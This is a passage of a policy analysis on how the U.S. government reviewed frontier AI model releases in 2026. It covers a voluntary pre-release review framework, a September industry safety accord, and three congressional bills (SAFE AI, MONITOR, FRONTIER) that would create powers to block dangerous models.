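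The administration replies that no law requires anyone to take part. HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary, although the law firm's own heading called the review "not-so 'voluntary'". The order also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. When the order came out, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described that clause as the end of proposals for an "FDA for AI", but noted that the same section built much of what a mandatory system would need.

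Selling a model without permission is not itself an offense today, though it would be under a licensing law. Officials who wanted to stop a sale would have to use another power, such as export controls, whose use against an online model is legally doubtful. A developer with enough money and patience might win in court.

In one respect, though, a voluntary system protects a company less than licensing would. An applicant who is refused a license usually gets reasons and can appeal. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no decision to appeal. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic has a similar drawback. The Atlantic Council contrasts it with the many export restrictions that BIS explains in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and concludes that the settlement gives the next company no clear guidance.

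For GPT-5.6, Conner's description is more accurate than the administration's. OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell, and it waited until the government agreed. One case is not enough to establish a system, so the answer depends largely on what happened to later models.

### Later releases

| Model | Early government access | Known delay or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Yes, OpenAI previewed it for federal agencies | At least 12 days in limited preview |
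| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic promised such access on June 30; no details are public | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, according to Altman | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Covered by the same promise; no details are public | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Covered by the same promise; no details are public | None known |

Altman said in early September OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The tone had changed markedly since June, perhaps because the review had become quicker or less intrusive, or because OpenAI saw no advantage in complaining.

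There is less evidence about Anthropic's models. The company had promised government partners early access to models that advance the frontier, which surely includes Fable 5.2 but may not include Opus 5. It probably kept that promise, because it had seen how easily Lutnick could restore the controls. But neither the companies nor the government must publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News.

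Outsiders cannot tell whether officials quickly approved Opus 5 or Anthropic released it without approval. But a strict licensing system would probably have affected what Anthropic sold, and Opus 5 went on sale with lighter cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5's. Officials either dropped their reported June demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass or never applied it to Opus 5.

Early access seems to be the practice that survived, with officials approving partners for some models through at least mid-September. Only one long wait before public release has been documented.

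### A second voluntary system

The White House later added a public agreement that gives the government a smaller role. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and board review. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

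The accord does not commit companies to getting approval for a release. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to report on themselves, and was looking for ways to verify their claims. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that their boards would aim to have independent committees review compliance by January 31, 2027.

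There is no sign that the accord replaced the secret framework, and it did not limit the Commerce Department's power to send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills that had been introduced or revised by early December, but not passed, would put federal power over frontier models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

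| Bill | How it would control releases | Would it have authorized an order like that of June 12? | Would it have constrained one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, emergency halting orders | Yes, most directly | Partly, once the standards existed |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Approval before release, with testing by independent organizations | Yes, though mainly before launch | Partly, by moving the main decision to an earlier date |
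| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's revised version) | Independent testing and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably, if officials judged the model dangerous | Very little |

These answers are inferences from the published comparison, and the exact wording of each bill could change them.

Under the SAFE AI Act, Lutnick could have openly halted Fable 5 for everyone, without a rule about foreigners that Anthropic could not follow. But he would have had to treat the model as unacceptably dangerous. Amazon's finding might not have justified that, because weaker models could reproduce it.

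The MONITOR Act would have required the government to decide before June 9 whether to approve Fable 5's launch. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That decision would have settled the argument over whether officials had approved the launch, but a jailbreak found two days after an approval would still have raised the question of whether to withdraw it.

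The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that version required developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Under those rules, officials might have learned of Amazon's finding from a formal report instead of a phone call, if a jailbreak counted as an incident.

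Hashim and colleagues mention nothing in any of the three that would stop Commerce from using export controls as it did in June. A court might decide that Congress, by creating a specific power to block models, meant officials to use that power instead. The Center for American Progress wants a more explicit limit. It would require disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government uses. That would have constrained the June order far more than a new blocking power alone.

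Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. Of the proposals, the Remote Access Security Act would come closest to providing the authority over remote use that the June order seemed to lack.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. In June, the company had endorsed a legal power to block unsafe releases.

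Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. For much of that time, the secretary could stop a model before developers had any standards to meet, a problem that also arose in June.
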